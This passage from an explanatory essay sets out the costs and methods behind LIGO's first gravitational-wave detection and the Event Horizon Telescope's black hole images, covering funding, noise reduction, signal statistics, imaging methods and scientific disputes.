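The $1.1 billion comes from AIP's *Bipartisan Excitement Distinguishes Hearing on Discovery of Gravitational Waves* (2016), a report on a congressional hearing held two weeks after the announcement. The $1.4 billion comes from LIGO's *NSF and the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory*, an undated fact sheet seemingly from around 2022. The two totals are consistent, because the $300 million difference over about six years is $50 million a year, close to the annual cost of running LIGO.

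NSF spent about $505 million building and upgrading the observatory. If the 2016 total covered the same things as the later total, NSF had also spent roughly $600 million on early development, operations and research awards. An estimate based only on construction would then leave out more than half of the spending.

Even the $1.1 billion leaves out the partners' $40 million and the separate detectors in Europe and Japan, which had helped develop the methods. It also leaves out most of the pay of the more than 1,000 scientists involved by 2016. At $100,000 each, the round number used above for the LHC, their salaries would come to over $100 million a year, about twice the cost of running the observatory. The true figure is probably lower, because many of them also taught or worked on other research.

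The marginal cost of the first detection was much smaller than the full cost. With LIGO already built, the upgrade that made the detection possible cost about $245 million, including the partners' share. But the upgrade relied on the original tunnels, tubes and buildings, and years of experience running them. The full cost is easier to attribute to the discovery than it was for the Higgs boson, because NSF built LIGO mainly to detect gravitational waves.

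### Reducing the noise

At high frequencies, above about 150 hertz, the main problem is shot noise. Light arrives at the sensor as separate photons, and their number fluctuates at random. More light makes these fluctuations smaller relative to the total. Advanced LIGO starts with a 20-watt laser beam, and a mirror at the input sends light back into the detector, which raises the power at the beam splitter to 700 watts. In each arm, light bounces back and forth many times between two mirrors, which builds the power up to 100 kilowatts and multiplies the effect of a gravitational wave on the light by about 300. Another mirror at the output widens the range of frequencies that the detector can measure well.

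Ground vibration is the main source of noise at low frequencies. Each mirror hangs at the bottom of a chain of four pendulums, which hangs from a platform that senses vibration and moves to cancel it. Together, the pendulums and platform reduce the ground motion reaching the mirror by a factor of more than ten billion above 10 hertz. The upgrade's largest improvement was below 60 hertz, where Advanced LIGO was more than ten times as sensitive as the original detectors.

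At the frequencies in between, heat matters most. Atoms in the mirrors and the fibres that hold them are always moving, which shifts the mirror surfaces slightly. The engineers hung 40-kilogram mirrors of very pure glass on glass fibres and gave them special coatings, because these materials lose little energy when they vibrate. That confines most of the thermal motion to a few narrow frequency bands that the analysis can ignore. Yet heat did not fully explain the noise in this middle range in 2015. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016) describe noise there as "poorly understood" in *GW150914*, a paper on how the team searched the data.

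Gas in the tubes would also disturb the light, so LIGO keeps the pressure below a millionth of a pascal, less than a hundred-billionth of normal air pressure. British institutions supplied the mirror suspensions, Germany's Max Planck Society supplied the laser, and an Australian group supplied equipment for positioning the mirrors and measuring their curvature.

Some noise comes in short bursts that can look like a signal. To help scientists recognise these bursts, each site has seismometers, microphones, magnetometers, radio receivers and a cosmic-ray detector, and about 100,000 further channels record the state of the equipment. The scientists created magnetic fields, radio waves, sounds and vibrations to test how strongly outside disturbances affect the detectors. From these tests they concluded that disturbances at the time of the 2015 signal could explain at most 6 per cent of its strength.

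NSF estimates that the upgrade makes the detectors about eight times as sensitive overall, which is more than they had achieved in their most sensitive band by 2015. Improving them further is often a better use of money than observing for longer, because the number of detections grows as the cube of sensitivity. NSF awarded $20.47 million for the next upgrade, A+, and Britain is contributing about £10 million. NSF expects A+ to make the detectors about two and a half times as sensitive as Advanced LIGO, which would increase the rate of detections roughly sixteenfold. Some of the A+ equipment was already running during the observing period that began in 2023.

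### The signal of 14 September 2015

At 09:50:45 Universal Time on 14 September 2015, a gravitational wave reached the detector at Livingston and, 7 milliseconds later, the one at Hanford. Physicists named it GW150914 after the date. A search that looked for any brief disturbance in both detectors, without using calculated waveforms, flagged it within three minutes. The signal rose from 35 to 150 hertz in about eight cycles over 0.2 seconds, then died away.

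General relativity links this rise in frequency to the masses of the two objects. For masses m₁ and m₂, the frequency f of the wave and the rate ḟ at which it increases determine a combination called the chirp mass:

(m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5) = (c³/G) × [(5/96) π^(−8/3) f^(−11/3) ḟ]^(3/5).

For GW150914 the chirp mass comes out at about 30 times the mass of the Sun, so the two objects together weighed at least 70 solar masses. Each orbit produces two cycles of the wave, so at 150 hertz the objects were circling each other 75 times a second. Two equal masses orbiting at that rate would be only about 350 kilometres apart. A pair of neutron stars would be too light. A neutron star and a black hole could have that chirp mass only if the black hole was so heavy that the two merged at a much lower frequency. That leaves black holes as the only known objects dense enough to get so close without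 touching.

### Searching with calculated waveforms

The more sensitive method is matched filtering, which compares the data with a waveform calculated in advance, called a template. If s is the data and h is now the template, the strength of the match at time t is

ρ²(t) = |⟨s|h⟩(t)|² / ⟨h|h⟩,

where

⟨s|h⟩(t) = 4 ∫ [s̃(f) h̃*(f) / Sₙ(f)] e^(2πift) df.

The tildes mark the data and the template split into their component frequencies, and the asterisk marks a complex conjugate. The integral runs over all positive frequencies. At each frequency, the computer multiplies the data by the template and divides by Sₙ, the noise power there, so noisy frequencies count for less. The exponential term slides the template along the data to test every possible arrival time. Dividing by ⟨h|h⟩ corrects for the template's size. The result, ρ, is the signal-to-noise ratio, and for steady noise alone ρ² averages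 2.

To see why this helps, suppose a wave lasts for 400 measurements and in each one is only half as large as the noise. If the noise in one measurement is 1 unit, then with the right template the wave's contributions add up to 400 × 0.5 = 200 units. The noise is positive as often as negative, so its sum grows only as the square root of the number of measurements, to 20 units. The wave is too small to see in any single measurement, but in the sum it is ten times as large as the noise. With the wrong template, the wave's contributions fall out of step with the template and partly cancel.

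Nobody knew the masses in advance, so the team needed a large set of templates. Abbott and colleagues used about 250,000, covering objects of 1 to 99 solar masses, with a combined mass of up to 100 solar masses, and a wide range of spins. They spaced the templates closely enough that a signal between two of them would lose no more than about 3 per cent of its signal-to-noise ratio. A 3 per cent loss reduces the distance at which the search can find a merger by 3 per cent and the volume it covers by about 9 per cent.

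Calculating a template means following the two objects as they spiral together, merge, and settle into a single black hole. While they are far apart and fairly slow, physicists can start from Newton's theory of gravity and add corrections from general relativity. These corrections stop working near the merger, where speeds approach that of light, so for that part physicists use numerical relativity, which divides space and time into small steps and solves Einstein's equations on a computer. For decades these simulations broke down before the black holes merged. Frans Pretorius published a successful one in 2005, and two other groups followed in 2006.

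Simulating all 250,000 mergers this way would have taken far too much computing. For pairs heavier than four solar masses, the team used a faster model that combines the corrections to Newton's theory with results from a limited number of simulations. Templates for lighter pairs needed only the corrections, because those pairs merge at frequencies too high for the merger to contribute much to the search.

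The team also reduced the computing needed for the search itself. Neighbouring templates are almost alike, so one of the two search programs sorted them into 248 groups of about 1,000. For each group, it then worked out a small set of basic shapes from which it could rebuild every template. Each group needed only 1 to 10 per cent as many shapes as templates, and the results matched those of the full calculation to within 0.1 per cent.

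Bursts of noise can still give a high ρ if they are loud enough. A second test therefore divides the template into frequency bands and checks whether each band contributes its expected share. The result, χ², is close to 1 for a real merger and larger for most bursts. When it exceeds 1, the search divides ρ by

{[1 + (χ²)³] / 2}^(1/6).

A χ² of 5, for example, halves the signal-to-noise ratio. The same template must also match in both detectors within 15 milliseconds. A wave moving at the speed of light takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between the sites, and the remaining 5 allow for errors in timing a weak signal.

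GW150914 had a combined signal-to-noise ratio of 24. The best-matching template gave only a rough idea of the masses, so the team compared the data with more detailed models. This gave estimates of 36 and 29 solar masses for the two merging black holes, each uncertain by about 4 or 5, and 62 for the final black hole.

### How often would noise look like this?

Physicists cannot block gravitational waves, so they cannot record noise alone. They estimate the noise by shifting one detector's data in time. If they move Livingston's data by a tenth of a second relative to Hanford's, a real wave no longer lines up, and any remaining coincidence must be chance. Each shift produces another artificial set of observations.

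The two detectors ran together for 18.4 of the 38.6 days between 12 September and 20 October. After the team removed periods of unstable operation and known disturbances, 16 days remained. Those 16 days contain about 14 million steps of a tenth of a second, enough for 14 million artificial copies, which add up to about 608,000 years of noise.

The probability of at least one false alarm as strong as the candidate is

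F = 1 − exp[−T(1 + n) / T_b],

where T is the real observing time, T_b is the artificial time and n is the number of false alarms in it that were at least as strong. Not one came close to GW150914, so n = 0. With T = 16 days and T_b = 608,000 years, F is about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The team had divided its templates into three classes, each of which could have produced a false alarm, so it multiplied this by three. The result, 2 × 10⁻⁷, corresponds to 5.1 sigma, or less than one false alarm in 203,000 years.

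This is only an upper limit. The signal was stronger than anything the noise produced, so the 5.1 sigma reflects how much data the team had for its shifts rather than how strong the wave was. With the same settings, this method needed at least about 12 days of usable data to reach five sigma, however strong the signal. Once the team had analysed the whole first observing run, the limit fell to about one false alarm in 1.7 million years, according to *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016). The second program estimated noise from events that appeared in only one detector. *Weak in the Presence of Beauty* (2026) gives its false-alarm probability as 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. That figure depends more heavily on assumptions about how noise behaves, and the LIGO team preferred to quote the weaker limit.

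Shifting the data would miss a disturbance, such as a distant magnetic storm, that reached both sites at nearly the same time. The team looked for such disturbances separately and found none that mattered. To avoid biasing the result, it had chosen its search settings using data from before 12 September and froze them when the first alert came in.

The next-best candidate that the same method found in those 16 days had a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.6. Noise would produce an event like it about once in 2.3 years, which gives a 2 per cent chance of one in 16 days, and the team did not claim it as a detection.

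### Detections since 2015

Detections have become routine after three upgrades and three more observing runs. According to *GWTC-5* (2026), a German report on the latest catalogue of events, LIGO and its partner detectors in Italy and Japan had found 390 signals by the end of January 2025, and scientists were still assessing another 68 candidates. The catalogue leaves out the last part of the fourth run. Three-quarters of the signals come from the first two parts of that run, when the detectors were finding three or four a week. Between April 2024 and January 2025 they found 161. LIGO's operating costs for those ten months were about $40 million, so each detection cost roughly $250,000, excluding the partner detectors and the scientists' pay. The full cost of the first detection was $1.1 billion.

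The strongest signal so far, GW250114, arrived in January 2025 and allowed sharper tests of general relativity. One tested Stephen Hawking's theorem that the total area of black hole horizons cannot shrink. For a black hole of mass M and spin a, where a runs from 0 to 1, the area is proportional to M²(1 + √(1 − a²)). GW150914, for example, came from the merger of black holes of 36 and 29 solar masses. If they were not spinning, their areas add up to 2 × (36² + 29²), or about 4,270 units. The final black hole had a mass of 62 solar masses and a spin of 0.67, which gives about 6,700 units. The area grew by more than half even though the system lost three solar masses, because area depends on the square of the mass.

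Testing the theorem requires a signal strong enough for physicists to measure the black holes before and after the merger separately. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *GW250114*, found that the signal agreed with Hawking's theorem. They also found that the final black hole behaved as general relativity predicts for a rotating black hole, which its mass and spin alone should describe completely. A new black hole vibrates briefly at certain frequencies, like a struck bell, and if the theory is right, physicists can calculate its mass and spin from any one of those tones. They can therefore test the theory by measuring several tones and checking that they all give the same mass and spin. SciTechDaily's *Astronomers Unveil Record-Breaking Haul of 161 New Black Hole Collisions* describes the first measurement of three such tones.

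In June 2026, Sizheng Ma of the Perimeter Institute in Canada and his colleagues reported finding "direct waves" in a later analysis of GW250114, according to the Chinese news report *科学家识别出来自黑洞碰撞的引力波信号* (冯, 2026). These waves are a part of the signal whose frequency depends on how fast the horizon rotates. This result is more tentative than the others because the team's estimates of the black hole's mass and spin rely on simplifying assumptions, and nobody has yet combined evidence from several events.

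LIGO's success did not secure its budget. The Spokesman-Review reported that in 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting its funding for the 2026 financial year from $48 million to $29 million and closing one of its two sites. This would have saved about 40 per cent of the operating budget, but the scientific loss would have been greater. With one site, LIGO could no longer compare data from its own two detectors, or estimate noise by shifting one detector's data in time against the other's. It would have to rely on the less sensitive Italian and Japanese detectors, and astronomers would find it harder to locate the source of a wave.

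Congress largely rejected the proposed cuts to science. The administration had asked for $3.9 billion for all of NSF, and ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* puts the amount enacted at $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before. That removed the main financial reason for closing a site, although the agency total does not show how much went to LIGO. The administration then asked for about $4.0 billion for 2027. In November 2026, Senate appropriators, unlike the House, proposed a modest increase for NSF, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. Congress has until 11 December to settle the budget.

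## What did it take to image a black hole's shadow?

Counting only the money spent on the project itself, imaging a black hole's shadow cost about a twentieth of what NSF had spent on LIGO by 2016. The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) team kept this cost low by borrowing nearly all its telescopes. It spent its own money on linking eight of them, recording their signals fast enough, and working out how to turn very incomplete measurements into an image. The team observed the black hole in M87 on four days in April 2017 and published the image on 10 April 2019.

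### A telescope as wide as the Earth

The shadow of a black hole that does not rotate is 2√27 gravitational radii across, so from a distance D it spans an angle of

θ = 2√27 GM / (c²D).

The black hole in M87 is about 6.5 billion times as massive as the Sun. That makes GM/c² about 9.6 billion kilometres and the shadow about 100 billion kilometres wide. M87 is 55 million light-years away, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ kilometres, so the shadow's angular width is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians, or about 40 microarcseconds.

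The finest detail a telescope can resolve is roughly λ/L, where λ is the wavelength and L is the width of the telescope. In very-long-baseline interferometry (VLBI), which combines recordings from separate dishes, L is the distance between the dishes. For M87, the longest distance was 10,700 kilometres (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019, *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. I*). At a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres, the array could resolve details of about 25 microarcseconds (1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians), and the shadow was only about one and a half times that width.

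Astronomers had little choice but to observe at a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres. At that wavelength the hot gas close to the black hole is transparent, the waves reach high, dry sites on the ground, and the Earth is just wide enough for telescopes spread across it to resolve the shadow. Longer radio waves cannot get out through the gas. RadioAstron, a satellite that observed together with telescopes on the ground, could resolve about 10 microarcseconds, but only at these longer wavelengths. Shorter waves lose more of their strength in the atmosphere, and receivers for them are noisier.

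M87's shadow, though, was wide enough for the array to resolve only if the higher of two disputed mass estimates was right. The motions of stars implied 6.2 billion solar masses and a shadow of about 38 microarcseconds, while the motions of gas implied 3.5 billion and about 21 microarcseconds, which was too small. Astronomers knew the mass of Sagittarius A* better, so it was the safer target in this respect.

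Smaller experiments came first. In the 1990s astronomers detected 1.3-millimetre signals between telescopes up to 1,100 kilometres apart. In 2007, with telescopes in Hawaii, California and Arizona, they found that Sagittarius A* emits radio waves from a region not much larger than its event horizon. Similar arrays in 2009 and 2012 measured the emission from M87 as about 40 microarcseconds across. That matched the expected size of the shadow, but the arrays had too few telescopes to show whether the source was a ring, a disc or a blob.

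### What the project paid for, and what it borrowed

The Event Horizon Telescope project cost $50 million to $60 million, according to an Associated Press report, Borenstein (2019), *First black hole picture*. Borenstein puts NSF's share at $26 million, slightly below the agency's own figure of $28 million. NSF gave that money in 22 awards over 19 years, or about $1.3 million an award, according to its fact sheet *Event Horizon Telescope*. A month after the image was announced, France Córdova, then NSF's director, told Congress that the project went through more than a decade of "piecemeal funding" before the agency reviewed it as a whole (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Event Horizon Telescope*, 2019).

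If NSF paid $28 million, other funders paid between $22 million and $32 million. They included agencies in East Asia, private foundations and the European Research Council, which gave a grant for a project called BlackHoleCam. The John Templeton Foundation gave $7.2 million to launch Harvard's Black Hole Initiative, which served as a command centre for the telescope. The initiative also brings physicists and philosophers together to study broader questions about black holes, so only part of that grant counts toward the cost of the image.

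The total probably leaves out much of the labour. More than 200 researchers worked on the project. At $100,000 each, the round number used above for the LHC and LIGO, their pay would come to over $20 million a year, and the whole budget would have covered less than three of the roughly ten years the work took. Many must have worked on it part-time or been paid from other budgets. The team also received help that never appeared as spending. The chip maker Xilinx donated processors, the Greenland Telescope project lent the South Pole Telescope an atomic clock, and national computing centres in the United States and Germany ran the simulations.

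Sheperd Doeleman, the EHT's director, told the same hearing that the project had "leveraged billions of dollars of international resources". The most important of these was ALMA, an array of 66 dishes in Chile's Atacama Desert that the United States, Europe and Japan run with several partners. Astronomers also use it for many other kinds of research. For the EHT, a purpose-built system combined the signals from 37 of ALMA's 12-metre dishes so that they worked like one dish 73 metres wide.

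NSF's fact sheet lists $169 million for 25 antennas in 2005. It puts that cost under a different array, the Very Long Baseline Array, probably by mistake. The same sheet gives that array ten sites and dates it to 1986, while ALMA received its first construction money in 2001. If the antennas were ALMA's, each cost about $6.8 million, and the 37 used for the image would have cost about $250 million, at least four times the EHT's entire budget.

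| Item | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| EHT project, all funders | $50 million to $60 million | This project |
| NSF's share of it | $28 million over 19 years | This project |
| Harvard's Black Hole Initiative | $7.2 million | Partly this project |
| 25 dish antennas, probably ALMA's | $169 million | Shared |
| US National Radio Astronomy Observatory, ten years from 2016 | $862 million | Shared |

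The last item pays for the American part of running ALMA, among much else. It is about $1.7 million a week, and the 2017 EHT campaign lasted about a week. Charging only for observing time would therefore add very little to the marginal cost, while the full cost includes eight observatories and runs to billions of dollars.

### Why ALMA mattered

For two telescopes observing together, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is

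S/N = η S √(2 Δν T) / √(F₁F₂).

Here S is the strength of the source, Δν is the width of the band of radio frequencies that the telescopes record, T is how long they add up the signal, and F₁ and F₂ are the noise levels of the two telescopes. The factor η = 0.88 allows for a small loss in digitising. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. II. Array and Instrumentation* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019) gives noise levels of 74 for ALMA and 4,700 for APEX, a single 12-metre dish on the same plateau. Replacing ALMA with APEX would have made the signal on every pairing with another site about eight times weaker. Making up for that through bandwidth would have required a band 64 times as wide.

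More observing time could not make up the difference either, because turbulence in the atmosphere scrambles the arriving waves, and astronomers could usually add up the signal for only about ten seconds. ALMA's signals were strong enough to reveal the atmosphere's effect above every other site within seconds. The team could then correct for that effect and add up the weaker telescopes' signals for minutes.

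Within limits, though, better electronics could substitute for larger dishes. Each site recorded 4 gigabits a second in the 2007 observations and 32 in 2017. Eight times the bandwidth raises the signal-to-noise ratio 2.8 times, the same improvement as giving every dish 2.8 times the area. Doeleman told Congress that faster recording makes it possible to use smaller dishes.

### From radio waves to usable data

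The EHT's telescopes are thousands of kilometres apart, too far to share one clock as the dishes in an ordinary array do. Each site has its own hydrogen maser, an atomic clock that drifts by about 0.15 trillionths of a second in ten seconds. One cycle of the 1.3-millimetre wave lasts about 4.3 trillionths of a second, so this drift is only about a thirtieth of a cycle. Satellite navigation signals align the recordings to within tens of billionths of a second, and computers then search for the exact offset between them.

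The recorders were the team's main hardware invention. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Haystack Observatory developed them, partly with NSF grants that go back nearly twenty years (Kurczynski, 2020, *Downloading data from black holes*). Each recorder writes 16 gigabits a second to 32 disks at once, so recording 32 gigabits a second takes two recorders and 64 disks. Ordinary disks can fail in thin air, so the team used sealed ones filled with helium. These ran for more than 10,000 hours in 2017, at altitudes of up to 5,100 metres, and none failed.

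The telescopes collected about 5 petabytes in seven days, according to PBS NewsHour's *Here is the first photo of a black hole* (2019). At 32 gigabits a second, each of the eight telescopes would have recorded for about 43 hours. Borenstein's figure of "hundreds of terabytes" is too low, since one telescope recording continuously would produce about 350 terabytes a day. The disks travelled by truck and aeroplane because no internet connection at the sites could have carried the data. Those from the South Pole travelled over 15,000 kilometres. The LHC's trigger has to discard nearly all of its data before storage, but the EHT team could keep all of its recordings and decide later how to process them.

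Half of the data, covering one band of frequencies, went to Haystack, and the other half to the Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy in Bonn. Computers at each centre, called correlators, lined up the recordings and multiplied them together, one pair of telescopes at a time. The two centres also processed a few identical recordings and found negligible differences. For each pair, the result is a number called a visibility,

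V(u,v) = ∫∫ I(x,y) e^(−2πi(ux+vy)) dx dy,

where I(x,y) is the brightness of the sky at each point and (u,v) is the separation between the telescopes, as the source sees it, measured in wavelengths. One visibility shows how strongly the image varies at one scale and in one direction. Close pairs of telescopes measure broad features and distant pairs measure fine ones. As the Earth turns, each pair's separation changes, and so it gathers more points.

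The team then had to remove errors from individual telescopes. It calibrated the data with three separate programs and compared the results. Phase errors at a single telescope cancel when the phases, meaning the positions of the wave's peaks and troughs, are added up around a triangle of three telescopes. If one telescope's clock or atmosphere shifts its phase by 50 degrees, the error adds 50 to one side of the triangle and subtracts 50 from another, so the sum stays the same. Using these sums loses some information, because the five sites that could see M87 form 10 pairs but only 6 independent sums.

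### Why many images fit the same data

Researchers could infer some of M87's structure before anyone made an image. For a thin ring of diameter d, the signal measured by a pair of telescopes (the visibility) falls to zero when they are 2.405/(πd) wavelengths apart. The signal from M87 nearly vanished at 3.4 billion wavelengths, or about 4,400 kilometres, which corresponds to a ring about 46 microarcseconds across. But a disc 70 microarcseconds wide, or two blobs 32 microarcseconds apart, can produce nearly the same dip.

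An image contains far more information than the telescopes measured. Adding a pattern to the image would not change the predicted data if the pattern varied only at scales and in directions that no pair of telescopes sampled. Katherine Bouman, who helped develop the imaging methods, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that an infinite number of images fit the data perfectly. She compared reconstructing the image to recognising a song played on a piano with many broken keys.

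To choose among those images, astronomers have to make assumptions. Brightness cannot be negative, and the source must lie within a limited area of sky. Beyond these, the EHT team used two methods. The traditional one, CLEAN, builds the image out of many points of light, places them one after another where the data call for them, and then blurs the result. The newer one, regularised maximum likelihood, searches for the image I that minimises

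J(I) = Σ α χ²(I) − Σ β S(I).

Each χ² measures how badly the image fits one type of data, and is about 1 for a good fit. Each S is a score for a property that astronomers think plausible, such as smoothness or compactness. The analyst chooses the weights α and β, which set how much the fit counts relative to plausibility. With too much weight on plausibility, the image no longer fits the data. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019) also warns in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* that restricting the area of sky incorrectly can create false structure, a problem that later became the centre of a dispute.

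### Four teams and 49,308 settings

No one had made an image at this wavelength by VLBI before, and everyone involved knew what a black hole was supposed to look like. To reduce the risk of persuading one another that they saw a ring, about 40 scientists split into four teams that could not discuss their results, or even which data looked unreliable. They compared images after seven weeks. Two teams had mainly used CLEAN and two the newer method, and all four had found a ring 38 to 44 microarcseconds across that was brighter in the south. The ring's thickness and brightness varied a good deal between teams.

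Working separately kept the EHT teams from copying each other, but gave them less protection against expectations they shared. *Coloring Black Holes* (2026) points out that this was not a blind analysis in the LHC's sense, because each team had all the data and could revise its image as often as it liked. The teams had practised beforehand on artificial data, and some of the test pictures, including one of a snowman, had nothing to do with black holes.

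A second stage relied less on judgement. The team wrote three automatic imaging programs and ran each with every combination of a wide range of settings, including some they expected to work badly. They tested every combination on the M87 data and on artificial data from four invented sources: a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs. They kept a combination only if its images of M87 fitted the data on all four days and its images of the invented sources were accurate to within the array's resolution.

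| Program | Method | Combinations tried | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | CLEAN | 1,008 | 30 (3.0%) |
| eht-imaging | Regularised maximum likelihood | 37,500 | 1,572 (4.2%) |
| SMILI | Regularised maximum likelihood | 10,800 | 529 (4.9%) |

Running all 49,308 combinations of settings on four days of data for M87 and for each invented source would produce roughly a million images. The tests were less strict for DIFMAP, which passed only after the team allowed for an extra 10 per cent error in the measurements. To check whether the procedure simply reproduced the shapes it had trained on, the team left out the disc and chose settings using the other three sources. All three programs still reconstructed the disc as a disc.

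Every accepted setting produced a ring for M87. The published picture is the average of three images, one made with each program's best setting, all blurred to the same resolution. The ring is 42 ± 3 microarcseconds across and at least ten times as bright as its centre.

### From a ring to a mass

Gas farther out also glows, so the bright ring is not exactly the edge of the shadow. To relate the two, the team ran 43 simulations of hot, magnetised gas around black holes, with different spins and magnetic fields. They then varied assumptions about the gas to produce more than 420 scenarios, and from these calculated over 62,000 images as the EHT would have seen them.

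The diameter of the ring is

d = α GM / (c²D).

If the ring marked the edge of a non-rotating black hole's shadow, α, the ratio of the ring's diameter to GM/(c²D), would be 10.4. In the simulated images it was about 11. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. VI* (2019) puts the offset between the measured ring and the true edge at up to about 10 per cent. Dividing the measured diameter of 42 microarcseconds by 11 gives 3.8 microarcseconds for GM/(c²D), which implies a mass of 6.5 ± 0.7 billion Suns. Using 10.4 instead would make the mass about 6 per cent higher.

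The simulations were far less useful for finding out what the gas is doing, because nearly all of them could match the image, including models with very different spins and magnetic fields. Other evidence narrowed the choice more. For example, M87's powerful jet counts against models in which the black hole does not spin.

### Is the ring real?

The strongest challenge comes from Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), who reanalysed the public data in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* and found no ring. Their image shows a bright core with two knots beside it, which they interpret as the start of M87's jet, and fainter emission along the jet. They argue that the ring comes from the array's uneven sampling combined with imaging too narrow an area of sky. With so few telescopes, even a single point of light appears surrounded by false bright spots. They report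 producing a ring of about 40 microarcseconds from simulated data of a single point.

The collaboration replied that four independent analyses, using varied techniques, had recovered the ring, and that the challenge rested on a flawed understanding of its data and methods. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino quote this reply in *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022) and respond that they suspect the other rings have the same origin. All the analyses do start from the same observations.

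The tests on artificial data are evidence that the ring is not an artefact, because the programs did not turn discs or pairs of blobs into rings. But all four invented sources had bright regions no more than about 70 microarcseconds wide, with only a faint jet beyond, so the tests did not directly cover a source with bright knots farther out. The collaboration argues that such knots would make the signals vary during the night in ways that a narrow image could not fit, and the programs accepted only images that fitted the signals.

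Miyoshi and colleagues say that their image fits the data better than the ring does, but this is a weak argument because infinitely many images can fit perfectly. In their follow-up, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), they acknowledge that nobody had seen the core and knots before, so the case for them rested entirely on the fit. They also discuss another group's observations of M87 at a longer wavelength, about 3.5 millimetres, which showed a ring about 64 microarcseconds across. Those data came from a different array, so they are better evidence of a ring than another analysis of the 2017 data would be. The larger size is plausible if the gas is less transparent at that wavelength and hides the inner part, but it means that this ring cannot confirm the 42-microarcsecond size.

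The evidence favours a ring. If there were no ring, the independent analyses, the tests on artificial sources and the second array would all have to be misleading in the same direction.

### How strictly does the ring test general relativity?

Doeleman told Congress that the team had put Einstein's theories to "the most stringent test yet". The collaboration's papers support a weaker claim. The image implies a shadow about 39.5 microarcseconds wide, about 5 per cent wider than the 37.6 expected from the motions of stars. Given the errors on both numbers, this agreement tests the theory to about 15 to 20 per cent. But the motions of gas had implied a shadow little more than half as wide as the one the team found. The team concluded that the gas measurement was wrong, though someone who trusted it could have concluded that the theory had failed.

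The shadow's shape gives another test. A black hole's spin distorts its shadow by at most about 4 per cent, but the image could show only that the ring is circular to within about 10 per cent, so it could not reveal the predicted distortion. The collaboration used this result to set a limit on the quadrupole moment, which describes how far spin flattens the black hole's gravitational field. The true value could differ from the prediction by as much as four times the predicted value.

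Some alternatives to a black hole are hard to rule out because many very dense objects would cast a shadow. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration concedes that a single image of a gravastar, a hypothetical object with a hard surface and no event horizon, could look very similar to one of a black hole. Some types of wormhole are easier to rule out because they would cast much smaller shadows than the one the collaboration measured. A sharper test would measure the thin ring of light that has looped around the black hole, because the size of that ring depends much less on the gas. *Measuring Photon Rings with the ngEHT* (2022) used simulated data to test the 2017 array and found that it could not usefully constrain the thickness of such a ring.

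Together, the image and LIGO's results support general relativity's prediction that a black hole's size is exactly proportional to its mass. LIGO's black holes have tens of times the Sun's mass and M87's has billions, so the evidence covers masses that differ by a factor of about 100 million. The proportionality could fail in a theory of gravity with a built-in length scale.

### Sagittarius A* and larger arrays

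Sagittarius A* is about 1,600 times less massive than M87's black hole but about 2,000 times closer, so its shadow looks slightly larger, at about 50 microarcseconds. The EHT observed both in the same week of 2017 but published the image of Sagittarius A* only in 2022. The main difficulty was that Sagittarius A* changes during a night's observation. Gas close to M87's black hole takes between 4.5 and 58 days to complete an orbit, depending on the black hole's spin, so the image barely changes in a night. Around Sagittarius A*, an orbit takes between 4 and 54 minutes. The telescopes need hours of the Earth's rotation to gather enough measurements, and Sagittarius A* changes many times in those hours. Interstellar gas also blurs its image.

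The team again divided into groups that worked separately. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that, unlike with M87, the groups already knew which data had caused trouble and were unwilling to submit only one picture, so the organisers let each submit three images or movies. The published image shows a ring of about the predicted size.

This ring is also in dispute. The Japanese group's reanalysis, *An independent hybrid imaging of Sgr A* (2024), found a source stretched east to west, and argued that the array's sampling can produce a ring of about 50 microarcseconds even from a single point or noise. It adds that the original team had more difficulty finding the ring in the 6 April data than in the 7 April data. That team also used black hole simulations to decide how to weight the changing data, so the image depends more on assumptions than M87's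 does.

Both problems would ease with more telescopes. Colin Lonsdale, the director of Haystack, told Congress that doubling the number of telescopes gives four times as much information, because the number of pairs roughly quadruples. The Greenland Telescope joined in 2018, when the recording rate also doubled to 64 gigabits a second. At that rate, a campaign with every telescope needs about 15 petabytes of storage. The collaboration also planned to observe at 0.87 millimetres, which would sharpen the resolution from 25 to about 17 microarcseconds with the same dishes.

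The project would have to pay for any purpose-built telescopes itself. At the 2005 price of $6.8 million each, ten 12-metre dishes would cost $68 million, more than the whole project had cost by 2019, and that excludes receivers, clocks, roads and power. Smaller dishes with faster recorders could be cheaper.

Satellites in low orbit would circle the Earth in about an hour and a half and quickly sample many separations between telescopes, which a movie of Sagittarius A* requires, but they would not make the array much wider. Directly resolving a ring of light 1 microarcsecond thick at 1.3 millimetres would take telescopes about 270,000 kilometres apart, roughly 70 per cent of the distance to the Moon. The EHT would have no existing telescopes to use at that distance.

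## Did theory remove experimental cost, postpone it or concentrate it?

Theory removed some of the experimental cost, postponed most of it and concentrated much of that in a few very large projects. It spared physicists a lot of searching in the wrong places, but it could not make a faint signal easier to measure, and most of the spending had to wait decades until the technology was ready. The balance differed between the three cases, mainly because the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) could use existing telescopes as its largest instruments, while the other two projects had to build theirs.

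### How theory narrowed the search

The theory did not predict the Higgs boson's mass, but in 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Harry Thacker showed that the mass could not be arbitrarily large. They imagined the heavy carriers of the weak force, the W and Z bosons, colliding with each other at very high energies. Quantum mechanics requires the probabilities of all the possible outcomes to add up to 1, a condition called unitarity. Without a Higgs boson, the calculated strength of the scattering grows with energy until it breaks this rule. The Higgs boson cancels the growth but leaves a constant remainder, which is larger for a heavier boson. For the most restrictive combination of particles, the remainder is

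a = 3G_F M² / (8π√2),

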